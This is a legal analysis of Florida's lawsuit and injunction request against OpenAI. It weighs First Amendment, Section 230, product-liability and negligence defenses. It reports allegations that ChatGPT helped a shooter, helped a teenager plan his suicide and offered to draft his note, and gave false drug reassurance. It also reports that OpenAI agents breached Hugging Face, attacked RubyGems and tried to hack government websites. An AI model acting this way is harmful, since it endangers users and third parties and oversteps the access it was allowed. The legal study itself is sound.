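A long line of decisions supports OpenAI's argument about factual information, and one of the earliest came from a federal judge in Florida. Ronny Zamora, a 15-year-old from Miami Beach, killed an elderly neighbor in 1977. He and his parents sued the three national television networks, claiming that ten years of violent programs had left him "involuntarily addicted" to them and unable to appreciate what he was doing. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), Judge Hoeveler dismissed the suit. He found that the networks had no legal duty and thought liability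 would violate the First Amendment, because broadcasters could not guess which scenes might affect an unusually susceptible viewer.

*Zamora* is a problem for Florida's addiction claims but less of one for its claims over the shooting. The Zamoras did not identify any particular program that had caused the crime, while Joshi quotes specific answers given to the person who allegedly used them.

In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), a 14-year-old boy died after apparently imitating a dangerous sexual practice described in the magazine. A jury awarded damages to his mother and a friend, but the Fifth Circuit reversed, finding no incitement because the article, though detailed, repeatedly warned readers not to try the practice. The court left open whether written material could ever count as incitement. The plaintiffs had tried the case on incitement alone, so the decision gives OpenAI only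 limited help against negligence claims.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on wrong information in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick and eat wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that Putnam had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and said the "gentle tug of the First Amendment" would have discouraged the court from creating one. But Putnam had only bought finished copies from a British publisher, and the court did not decide what the authors owed their readers. OpenAI's position is arguably closer to an author's.

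The case factually closest to the Florida State University shooting is *James v. Meow Media* (2002). In 1997 a 14-year-old boy shot and killed three students at a Kentucky high school. Their parents sued the makers of violent video games, a film and pornographic websites he had used. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit mainly under Kentucky's negligence law, because it was not foreseeable that games and a film would lead a boy to commit murder. It added that imposing liability for the ideas in the games and film would raise serious First Amendment problems.

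All these decisions reflect a fear that if publishers were liable for what their most dangerous reader does, which they cannot control, they would have to write for that reader. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) raises a related concern that civil suits can be used to suppress speech. One of its examples is *Trump v. Selzer*, in which Donald Trump sued an Iowa pollster whom FIRE defended.

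OpenAI would much prefer a ruling that places ChatGPT in this line of cases. Joshi's and Mall's case numbers include different judges' initials, so unless the federal court combines the suits, two judges may have to decide the same First Amendment question and could answer it differently.

### How a conversation differs from a book

The best response to the publisher cases is that ChatGPT was talking to one person, while Putnam did not know which of its readers were about to eat a mushroom. ChatGPT could react to what Ikner typed, and it allegedly remembered some of what he had told it before.

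In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a traveling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced to find him and forced another car off the road, killing the driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defense. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a 19-year-old killed himself after listening to recordings by Ozzy Osbourne, and his parents sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court dismissed the case. It distinguished *Weirum* because Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier, with no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners".

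ChatGPT interacts with particular users, but the radio station urged its listeners to hurry, while ChatGPT did not urge Ikner to attack anyone in the answers Joshi quotes. The interaction strengthens her case mainly as evidence of what OpenAI could have noticed, and only slightly as evidence that ChatGPT encouraged him.

Private speech can also receive less protection than public debate. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a construction company was bankrupt. The Supreme Court made it easier for the builder to recover damages because the report concerned no public issue. The plaintiffs could argue that the same reasoning applies to a chat that only one person read. OpenAI would reply that school shootings and news coverage of them are matters of public concern, even when one person asks about them in private.

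Liability could also limit other people's access to lawful speech. A bookseller who loses a lawsuit may withdraw a book from all its customers. A personalized service could in theory refuse a question from a threatening user and answer the same question for a hunter, which would limit the damage to lawful speech. In practice, OpenAI would have to decide which prompts look threatening across hundreds of millions of users, and it would probably refuse many harmless questions to be safe. Personalization therefore reduces the risk to lawful speech that concerned courts in the publisher cases, but doesn't remove it.

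Joshi can avoid much of this argument because she also alleges that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert a human when police might need to investigate. Mall says OpenAI had the means, quoting the company's description of a small team that reviews the conversations of users who are planning to harm others, can ban accounts, and may contact the police about an imminent threat. A duty to use such a system would restrict speech very little, because OpenAI could comply without changing ChatGPT's answers. Law360's summary of Joshi's reply emphasizes conduct, which is consistent with this theory. The theory's main weakness is that negligence law seldom requires one person to protect another from a third party's crime.

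### When the user is the person harmed

Florida's allegations also include "instructions to children considering suicide," according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The First Amendment exceptions apply differently to this speech, partly because *Brandenburg* refers to lawless action and *Giboney* to criminal conduct, and suicide is not a crime.

The Minnesota Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). A man had posed online as a suicidal nurse and encouraged two people to kill themselves, and both did. The court held that the exception for speech integral to a crime did not apply, because suicide was legal. It struck down the parts of a state law that prohibited encouraging or advising suicide. But it upheld the ban on assisting suicide, even when the assistance is only words, because the state's interest in preserving life was strong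 enough to justify that narrow ban.

Florida law treats deliberately assisting a suicide as manslaughter, so speech that provides such help could fall within *Giboney*. The allegations about Adam Raine fit this description better than anything in the Ikner chats. ChatGPT allegedly helped Raine plan his death and offered to write the first draft of his suicide note. An offer to draft a particular boy's suicide note is hard to describe as general information that he misused. Because the law requires deliberate assistance, the state would still have to prove OpenAI's own intent.

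The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court accepted a lower mental state in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). Michelle Carter, who was 17, had pressured her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself, and told him to go through with it when he hesitated. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts requires only wanton or reckless conduct. The court rejected her First Amendment defense, treating her words as integral to that crime. The state's lawyers could use *Carter* to argue that recklessness is enough when someone pushes a vulnerable person toward suicide in a private conversation. However, Carter knew what her boyfriend was doing, and she was a person whose state of mind a judge could assess.

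Knowledge is nevertheless easier to prove in self-harm cases, since a user who is thinking about suicide often says so. A man with bipolar disorder alleges in a San Francisco lawsuit that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He does not need to prove that ChatGPT should have inferred a hidden plan to hurt strangers. OpenAI also has a different policy for self-harm. It said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, so a claim would focus more on what ChatGPT told the user.

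Sam Nelson died after ChatGPT allegedly gave him false reassurance about combining two drugs. OpenAI would cite *Winter*. The state can answer that ChatGPT composed the advice itself in reply to Nelson's question, so its error is more like a pharmacist's than a bookseller's. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment does not protect every lie, but it also refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. A judge would still have to choose between negligence and a stricter standard.

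A single case can involve both violence and self-harm. In Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself blames ChatGPT for both deaths. In April 2026, Seeborg, the judge in *Bouck*, let the suit continue despite a parallel case in state court. That ruling was procedural and did not settle the First Amendment question. If he reaches that question, he could hold that ChatGPT's encouragement of the man's suicide is unprotected but its role in the killing is protected, or the reverse.

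The suicide conversations give Florida a stronger response to a First Amendment defense than the Ikner chats do. But Raine lived in California and Nelson in Texas, and Florida's negligence and product liability counts depend on harm in Florida. To make the stronger argument in those counts, the Florida Attorney General's Office would need evidence of a similar conversation with someone in the state.

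## The request to halt model development and keep minors off ChatGPT

The temporary injunction that Uthmeier requested on September 28, 2026, would restrict OpenAI before the court has decided whether the company broke the law. The request therefore raises a harder free speech problem than the claims for damages do.

### What the state asked for

The table lists the main orders as *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes them. It pairs each order with the count in the June complaint that seems to support it best.

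| Order sought | Best supporting count | What it would restrain |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI models without independent guardrails | X (public nuisance) | Research and training |
| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | I (unfair practices) | Minors' access to every answer |
| No misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy | III (deceptive practices) | OpenAI's own statements |
| No humanlike manner, including first-person language | III | The wording of answers |
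| No prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | I | Design, and partly the answers |
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | IV (children's data) | Data collection |

The state wants the court's orders to bind Altman as well as OpenAI, according to Law360. It also seeks a separate order on young children's data, probably as a fallback, since that order would hardly be needed if the judge kept every minor off ChatGPT.

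Much of the evidence for the development halt concerns OpenAI's agents rather than teenagers or shootings. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. According to the motion, they breached Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), attacked the RubyGems coding service, tried to hack US government websites and got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The state also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that investigators know of no real-world harm from most of the incidents they have examined so far.

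The state's lawyers also use the AI industry's own statements against it, according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reprints part of an Ars Technica story. For example, Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The OpenAI essay "An Alien Mind" and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees both supported enforced slowdowns if necessary. The motion therefore says OpenAI has asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

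OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a reasonable answer to the argument about the mast, because a company can consistently support a rule that also slows its competitors while opposing an order that slows only itself. OpenAI had also just announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It could cite the pause as evidence that a court order was unnecessary, although the state would respond that OpenAI can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

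Digital Policy Alert lists the motion as "under deliberation", and there are no reports of a hearing. Axios first called it an emergency request but later corrected that, so a two-month wait is not especially surprising.

### Florida's test for a temporary injunction

A party seeking a temporary injunction in Florida normally has to show that it is substantially likely to win the case, that it faces a threat of irreparable harm, that no other remedy, such as damages, would be adequate, and that the order would serve the public interest. The state has less to prove. FDUTPA allows the attorney general to seek an injunction against anyone who has violated it or is likely to. In *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), a Florida appeals court explained that when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power (its general authority to protect public health and safety), judges presume irreparable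 harm and ignore alternative remedies. The main disputes would then be over the likelihood of success, where OpenAI's defenses matter, and the public interest.

The presumption helps the state most where a statute forbids the conduct. FDUTPA forbids deceptive advertising but has no rule about training AI models. To seek a halt to model development, the state relies on public nuisance law and calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". Florida's nuisance statute mostly covers physical premises, such as a "building, booth, tent, or place" that injures the community's health. A language model does not obviously fit that description, though the state can also rely on the broader nuisance law that judges have developed.

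The evidence about agents may also fall outside the lawsuit, because the June complaint is about what ChatGPT does to its users. In *Kaimowitz v. Orlando* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit said that a court should not issue a temporary injunction over a matter wholly outside the lawsuit. That ruling doesn't bind the Highlands County judge, and the state could amend its complaint to include the agents. Until it does, OpenAI can argue that the hacking incidents don't show that Florida is likely to win on any of its ten counts.

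A California court considered a request that was much easier to grant. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she asked the court to order OpenAI to keep him off all its products and check that he had not opened new accounts. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order applied to only one user, whose account OpenAI had already suspended, and the woman said she was in immediate danger.

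### Whether Section 230 reaches injunctions

Under *Medytox*, Section 230 can block an injunction as well as damages, but OpenAI would still have to show that the order treats it as the publisher of someone else's information.

Few of the requested orders concern information provided by someone else, which is what Section 230 covers. OpenAI writes its own safety statements, collects its own data, and decides whether ChatGPT calls itself "I." Models that have not been built have not yet carried anyone's information. OpenAI's best Section 230 argument is against the order on minors, to the extent that the state justifies it with answers that quote web pages. Even then, an order that covers every conversation depends very little on those pages. The First Amendment is therefore the more important defense to the motion.

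### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens. The leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), also began as a public nuisance suit. Jay Near published a Minneapolis newspaper that accused officials of tolerating gangsters. A judge shut it down under a Minnesota law that treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that officials could sue Near for libel if he had lied about them, but the state could not stop him from publishing. Hughes allowed exceptions in extreme cases, such as publishing the sailing dates of troopships during a war.

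An injunction is more dangerous to speech than damages partly because someone who disobeys it usually cannot defend himself by proving that it was unconstitutional. A publisher who expects to win a libel suit, by contrast, can print the story and defend it later. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders who had marched in defiance of an injunction without first asking a court to lift it. If the Highlands County judge issued a mistaken order, OpenAI would have to obey it until a court changed it.

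The Supreme Court reduced that danger in *National Socialist Party v. Skokie* (1977), which requires a state that restrains speech to offer either immediate appellate review or a stay. Florida allows an immediate appeal from an injunction, so OpenAI could ask the Sixth District for both immediate review and a stay.

An injunction can affect speech without being a prior restraint. *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994) concerned a Florida judge's order limiting protests outside an abortion clinic. The Supreme Court held that an injunction that does not target the content of speech must burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. This test is stricter than the one for an ordinary law, because a judge writes an injunction for a particular defendant and can more easily single out an unpopular one. States can still pass it, so Florida would do better to describe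 the orders it seeks as aimed at dangerous conduct rather than at anything ChatGPT or OpenAI says.

### Whether training a model is speech

OpenAI's main precedents against a development halt come from disputes over encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but federal export rules required a license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was expression and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no right to prompt review in court. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

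In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to the state. Eric Corley's hacker magazine posted a program that decrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an injunction against posting it, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did on a computer and not any ideas it conveyed.

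The state can make a similar argument about OpenAI's models, and in some ways a better one. Corley published code that people could read, but training produces billions of numbers that even OpenAI's engineers can't read as they would a program, so the reasoning in *Junger* barely applies to those numbers. An agent that breaks into a server also isn't communicating an idea to anyone. And an order against training would leave OpenAI's engineers free to argue with Uthmeier, publish papers and share their source code.

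OpenAI would answer that a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by restricting what is needed to produce speech instead of the speech itself. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. If ChatGPT's answers are protected, a ban on training its next model would prevent future protected speech, much as a ban on new printing presses would prevent future newspapers.

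The state's best response is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because customers used it for prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state was acting against conduct that had nothing to do with reading. Hacking by AI agents is arguably the same kind of conduct. However, New York acted against conduct that had already occurred in that store, while Florida wants to restrict models that have not done anything yet. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), the Court rejected a Texas nuisance law that let judges stop a theater from showing unnamed films because it had shown obscene ones in the past.

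Treating training as conduct is probably the better view, at least when the state's reason is that agents break into computers. The order would still fail because it is too broad. Preventing break-ins is a significant interest, but a halt on all new models would also cover one that only answers questions and cannot act on other computers. The judge could instead restrict what OpenAI's agents may connect to, or require OpenAI to contain a new model until someone has tested it.

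The requirement for "third-party approved safety guardrails" raises a problem similar to the one in *Bernstein*. Unless the order names the reviewer, the standard and a deadline, OpenAI could wait indefinitely for an approval that no one is required to give. Florida's procedural rules separately require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids.

### Effects outside Florida

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so a halt on development would mostly restrain work in other states. The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) at first seems to make this less of an obstacle. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, and most of the affected farms were in other states. Justice Gorsuch's opinion for the Court rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in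 practice it controls business outside the state.

But California regulated only the pork sold in California. The equivalent order would forbid OpenAI to offer a new model to people in Florida without the guardrails. A ban on development goes further, because it would apply even to a model that OpenAI trained and tested in another state and never released. Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which several justices objected to an Illinois takeover law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to Illinois. OpenAI is connected to Florida through its many users there, but a model it hasn't released may have no connection to the state.

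States can sometimes act against dangers that begin elsewhere. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Supreme Court granted Georgia relief against smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were killing its forests. Uthmeier's lawyers make a comparable argument when they warn that an OpenAI agent could compromise a water supply or shut down a power grid. But Georgia sued in the Supreme Court, which can hear disputes that cross state lines, and the damage was already happening within Georgia. None of the incidents named in news reports about the motion has an obvious connection to Florida.

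If the court has jurisdiction over OpenAI, the judge can order the company to change its conduct anywhere, including California, and fine it for refusing. The constitutional problem is whether Florida may impose the restriction at all. Limiting the order to models offered in Florida would remove most of that problem. The narrower order would probably still influence OpenAI's development, since few companies would want to give up the state's customers.

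### Keeping minors off ChatGPT

An order keeping minors in Florida off ChatGPT has a clear local connection, but it would block much more protected speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that minors have First Amendment rights and that a state has no general power to decide which ideas they may encounter. California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, which the Court found insufficient. Florida's evidence about loneliness and cognitive decline has a similar weakness.

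California also restricted only certain games, and parents could still buy them for their children. A complete ban on minors using ChatGPT would block help with algebra homework as well as conversations about suicide, and it would override parents who want their children to use it. If ChatGPT's answers are speech that users have a right to receive, an order this broad is very hard to justify.

The state can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Thomas applied a less demanding test than the one in *Brown* because minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so the law burdened only adults, and only incidentally. Florida has a similar law for adult sites, which applies when a "substantial portion" of a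 site's material is harmful to minors, according to Free Speech Coalition's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). ChatGPT is not that kind of site, so *Paxton* would support an order that made OpenAI check ages before ChatGPT produced sexual material, but not one that kept minors from asking about subjects such as the Civil War.

Florida's social media law is a more promising comparison for the state. The law, part of a 2024 act known as HB 3, bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. It covers platforms that many young people use for at least two hours a day and that have features such as infinite scrolling or autoplay. Two trade groups challenged the law, and in June 2025 federal judge Mark Walker in Tallahassee blocked it because it probably violated the First Amendment. In November 2025 a divided Eleventh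 Circuit panel let the state enforce it during the appeal. The majority thought the law was probably valid because it targeted addictive features, not the content of posts.

The state could say the same about ChatGPT's flattery and its habit of prolonging conversations. But the November ruling only predicted the outcome of the appeal, and it does not bind a state judge. It also fits this motion poorly, because the legislature did not restrict 16- and 17-year-olds and let parents decide for slightly younger teenagers, while Uthmeier wants a judge to exclude everyone under 18. Platforms can also avoid HB 3 by removing the addictive features. An order modeled on that law would let minors use a version of ChatGPT without those features, and it would have a much better chance than a ban. However, the state would have to rely less heavily on ChatGPT's dangerous answers, because a restriction based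 on what ChatGPT tells minors is a restriction on content.

### Safety statements and first-person language

The state has a better chance with the order on safety statements, because misleading advertising has no First Amendment protection. In *Central Hudson*, the Supreme Court suggested in a footnote that the usual rules on prior restraint may not apply to commercial speech. However, in *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Court upheld an order that a newspaper stop sorting job advertisements by sex, but stressed that the order would not take effect until the courts had finally decided that the advertisements were unprotected. A temporary injunction would restrict OpenAI's statements before any such decision.

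A judge could still reasonably forbid a particular factual claim before trial, after hearing evidence that it is probably false. The claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is a good candidate because the parties can test it and OpenAI would lose little by withdrawing an advertisement for a few months. An order against "misrepresenting" ChatGPT's safety would be much weaker because it would require OpenAI to obey FDUTPA without identifying which statements violate it. The company's lawyers would probably advise it to avoid discussing safety.

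Uthmeier's slogan for the motion, "Stop calling it safe", shows how broad such an order could be. If the order followed the slogan literally, Altman could violate it by defending ChatGPT's safety in a newspaper interview or a Senate hearing. Those statements are part of a political debate in which Uthmeier participates, and a judge could not forbid them without contradicting *Near*.

The order on ChatGPT's humanlike manner is harder to defend because it would dictate the wording of answers. The state regards first-person language as deceptive, but "I found three recipes" does not necessarily imply that a person found them. If the worry is that some users believe ChatGPT is human, the judge could forbid it to claim to be human, or could require a notice that it is not. Either would burden far less speech than a ban on first-person language.

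An order against prolonging conversations would be easier to justify if it named a specific design feature, such as notifications that urge a user to return. Otherwise, OpenAI could not tell whether ChatGPT may still ask a useful follow-up question.

OpenAI's free speech argument is weakest against the order on children's data, because that order would not restrict ChatGPT's answers. To get that order before trial, the state mainly needs better evidence that OpenAI knows which of its users are under 13.

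## Defenses that remain without either immunity

If OpenAI loses on both Section 230 and the First Amendment, the state still has to prove each count under Florida law. According to Law360, OpenAI is already making ordinary tort arguments in the private suits over the Florida State University shooting. Each of those arguments could defeat only some of Florida's counts.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

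Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by an unreasonably dangerous product even if it was careful. The Florida Supreme Court adopted the rule in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), after a reversing road grader hit a pedestrian, and extended it to bystanders. The rule could therefore, in principle, cover the people Ikner shot. But if ChatGPT is not a product, Counts VII and VIII fail.

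OpenAI's closest Florida precedent is *Cardozo v. True* (1977). A woman became ill after tasting a poisonous plant while following a recipe, and sued the shop that sold her the cookbook. The Second District held that a bookseller's implied warranty covers the physical book but not the author's advice. The Highlands County judge must follow that holding unless another district disagrees. However, the case concerned a warranty claim against a shop, and OpenAI is more like the cookbook's author than the shop.

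In *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product for purposes of strict liability. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. It also said that software that fails to do its job might be a product. ChatGPT resembles the encyclopedia when it explains how a handgun works and the chart when it carries out a task. Most of the dangerous exchanges in Florida's complaint involve explanations rather than tasks.

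The state can rely on *Garcia* only for defects in ChatGPT's design, and much of what the state calls design is the content of ChatGPT's responses.

OpenAI will point out that the Florida Attorney General's Office also calls ChatGPT an online service, as it must for Count IV. The two labels don't necessarily conflict, since a company can provide a service through a defective app. Even if they did, a plaintiff may plead alternatives.

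The state's vague description of a safer chatbot matters less if the judge accepts that ChatGPT is a product. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect without proposing a better design, by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

California's courts may address the product question first. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), plaintiffs filed seven suits there in 2025 blaming OpenAI for users' suicides. An appellate ruling in one of them would not bind a Florida judge, but it would be much more thorough than anything now available.

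### The duty to prevent a stranger's crime

Negligence requires a duty of care, and the judge decides whether one exists. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a person whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" generally has a duty to reduce the risk. The state will argue that releasing a poorly tested chatbot to millions of people created such a zone.

OpenAI answers that Florida law does not ordinarily require anyone to stop another person from committing a crime. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), the Third District held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn a man whom his patient later killed. The court thought it unfair to make psychiatrists liable for failing to predict violence. If a psychiatrist has no such duty after examining a patient, it is hard to see why a company would have one after its software answered a user's questions. Florida's legislature later required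 psychiatrists to tell the police about certain specific threats, but Ikner made no such threat in the exchanges the plaintiffs have quoted.

A better precedent for the state is *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997). A very drunk man bought a rifle from a K-Mart clerk, who had to fill in part of the paperwork for him, and shot his former girlfriend. The Florida Supreme Court allowed her to hold the store liable because a seller should not hand a gun to someone obviously unfit to have it. The state can argue that ChatGPT likewise kept helping a user who showed signs of danger. The comparison depends on how obvious those signs were. Joshi relies on Ikner's chats as a whole, whereas a clerk can tell from one encounter that a customer is very drunk.

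The state could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by reviewing some dangerous conversations and reserving the option of calling the police. In *Clay Electric v. Johnson* (2003), the Florida Supreme Court held that a company that had agreed to maintain streetlights could be liable after a truck killed a boy walking to his school bus in the dark. State prosecutors conducting a criminal investigation have subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes (Fortune, 2026), and the civil lawyers will want the same documents. But this kind of duty usually requires the defendant to have increased the danger or led somebody to rely on the defendant's help. Nobody at the university was relying on OpenAI to watch Ikner. Holding a company liable merely because it has a review team would also discourage other companies from creating one.

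The families suing over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have stronger evidence on this point. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account because of troubling chats, and that the shooter opened another. The ban makes it hard for OpenAI to claim it did not know the shooter was dangerous, although it may still deny that it had a duty to tell the police.

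A ruling that OpenAI had no duty to strangers would remove the shooting and the University of South Florida killings from Counts V and VI. It would not end those counts, because the state also alleges harm to ChatGPT's users, and a company's duty to its customers is much easier to establish.

The state lists Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old from Florida, among the users it says GPT-4o harmed, and his case may be particularly important. His mother alleges in her own lawsuit that he asked ChatGPT what would make its reviewers report his suicide plan to the police. If she is right, he gave OpenAI's systems far clearer notice than Ikner did. The state could also use his case to connect its self-harm allegations to Florida.

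### Causation

One of OpenAI's two arguments about causation is that Ikner would have attacked the university anyway. If public sources already contained what ChatGPT told him, as the company maintains, the state must show that getting the information from ChatGPT made a difference. As a student at the university, Ikner could easily have learned without ChatGPT that the student union was busy at lunchtime.

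Prosecutors say ChatGPT helped Ikner more broadly, advising him on the place and time, the type of gun and ammunition, and whether the gun would be useful at short range (Fortune, 2026). Joshi alleges that ChatGPT's "unsafe product conditions" were a substantial factor in her husband's death, according to CyberScoop. The minutes before the attack probably matter most. If Ikner could not have fired his gun without ChatGPT's explanation, the state has a strong argument that the explanation helped cause the deaths. The chat logs should show what he already knew.

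OpenAI's other argument is that Ikner's decision to kill people broke the chain of causation. But under Florida law, a crime does not protect a careless defendant if the crime was foreseeable. In *Vining v. Avis* (1977), a thief took a rental car that the company had left unattended with the keys in the ignition, then injured someone in a crash, and the Florida Supreme Court let the victim sue the company. The state would cite OpenAI's 2023 warning that its model might advise people on committing crimes. OpenAI would respond that a warning about crimes in general did not make this attack foreseeable. Florida judges often leave such disputes to the jury, so this argument may not end Counts V to VIII before trial.

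If the state wins on its claims over the shooting, OpenAI may not be able to reduce the damages by assigning most of the blame to Ikner. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a negligent store could not divide responsibility for a parking lot shooting with the gunman. The legislature changed the rule for certain property owners in 2023, but this would not help OpenAI.

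In November 2025, OpenAI argued in response to the Raine family's suit that Adam Raine's suicide "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

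The earlier suicidal thoughts are serious evidence for OpenAI, though worsening an existing danger can also be a cause of death. The 100 referrals are more ambiguous, because they show that ChatGPT did not simply encourage him but also suggest that OpenAI's software repeatedly detected a risk and kept the conversation going. Florida's courts have not treated suicide as automatically breaking the chain of causation. In *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016), the Florida Supreme Court let a family pursue a malpractice claim against a doctor whose patient killed herself after her symptoms returned. It held that a doctor has no general duty to prevent an outpatient's suicide but must still treat her competently.

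If Florida can't prove causation for an incident, Counts V to VIII and the damages claim for fraud in Count IX would fail, at least for that incident. Civil penalties under FDUTPA would be little affected, because a deceptive advertisement can violate the law before it hurts anyone.

### The state's own losses

Tort law normally compensates the person who was hurt, but Florida is suing largely over injuries to other people. Its lawyers say the attorney general can bring common-law claims whenever the public interest requires. A federal appeals court gave that position some support in *Florida v. Exxon* (1976), when it recognized the office's broad common-law powers.

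The power to sue does not entitle the state to damages, though. Florida's wrongful death law gives the claim over Tiru Chabba's death to the representative of his estate, and Joshi is already suing. The state would have to prove its own losses, such as the cost of medical care or policing, and its complaint gives no figures for them.

Miami-Dade County used a similar theory when it sued gun makers over what shootings had cost it, and the Third District upheld the dismissal in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001). Florida's attorney general has more authority than a county, but OpenAI can still argue that the state's expenses are too far removed from anything ChatGPT did. This could be a better defense to Counts V to VIII than any argument about a particular conversation.

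### Aiding and abetting

The state's lawyers write that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters, but none of the ten counts is for aiding and abetting. OpenAI would still cite aiding-and-abetting law to argue that the state wants liability for assisting a crime without proving what such liability requires.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They said the companies knew that the Islamic State recruited on their platforms but let their algorithms recommend its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing. The companies had treated the terrorists like other users, and the plaintiffs had not shown that, by doing so, the companies knowingly gave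 substantial help to the nightclub attack.

The Court applied the same principle in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and did nothing to stop them. The Court, again unanimous, held in an opinion by Justice Kagan that indifference to what customers do is not enough to establish aiding and abetting.

Both rulings interpreted federal statutes, so they do not control Florida tort law. But both drew on the common law, and Florida's courts also require knowledge and substantial assistance. The state could distinguish *Taamneh* because Twitter's algorithm only passed along what others had posted, while ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions one after another. That difference may help the state show substantial assistance, but it does not help prove knowledge, and an aiding and abetting claim over Ikner would probably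 fail on that element.

The state did not plead an aiding claim, so winning this argument would not by itself defeat any count. A careless defendant can be liable in negligence for a crime it did not knowingly assist, as K-Mart was. *Taamneh* better supports OpenAI's argument about duty, because Justice Thomas also doubted that communication companies must cut off customers who use their services for crimes.

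### What FDUTPA excludes

Section 501.212 of the Florida Statutes lists claims and conduct that FDUTPA does not cover. It makes no exception for suits by the attorney general, so the same limits apply to the state as to a private plaintiff.

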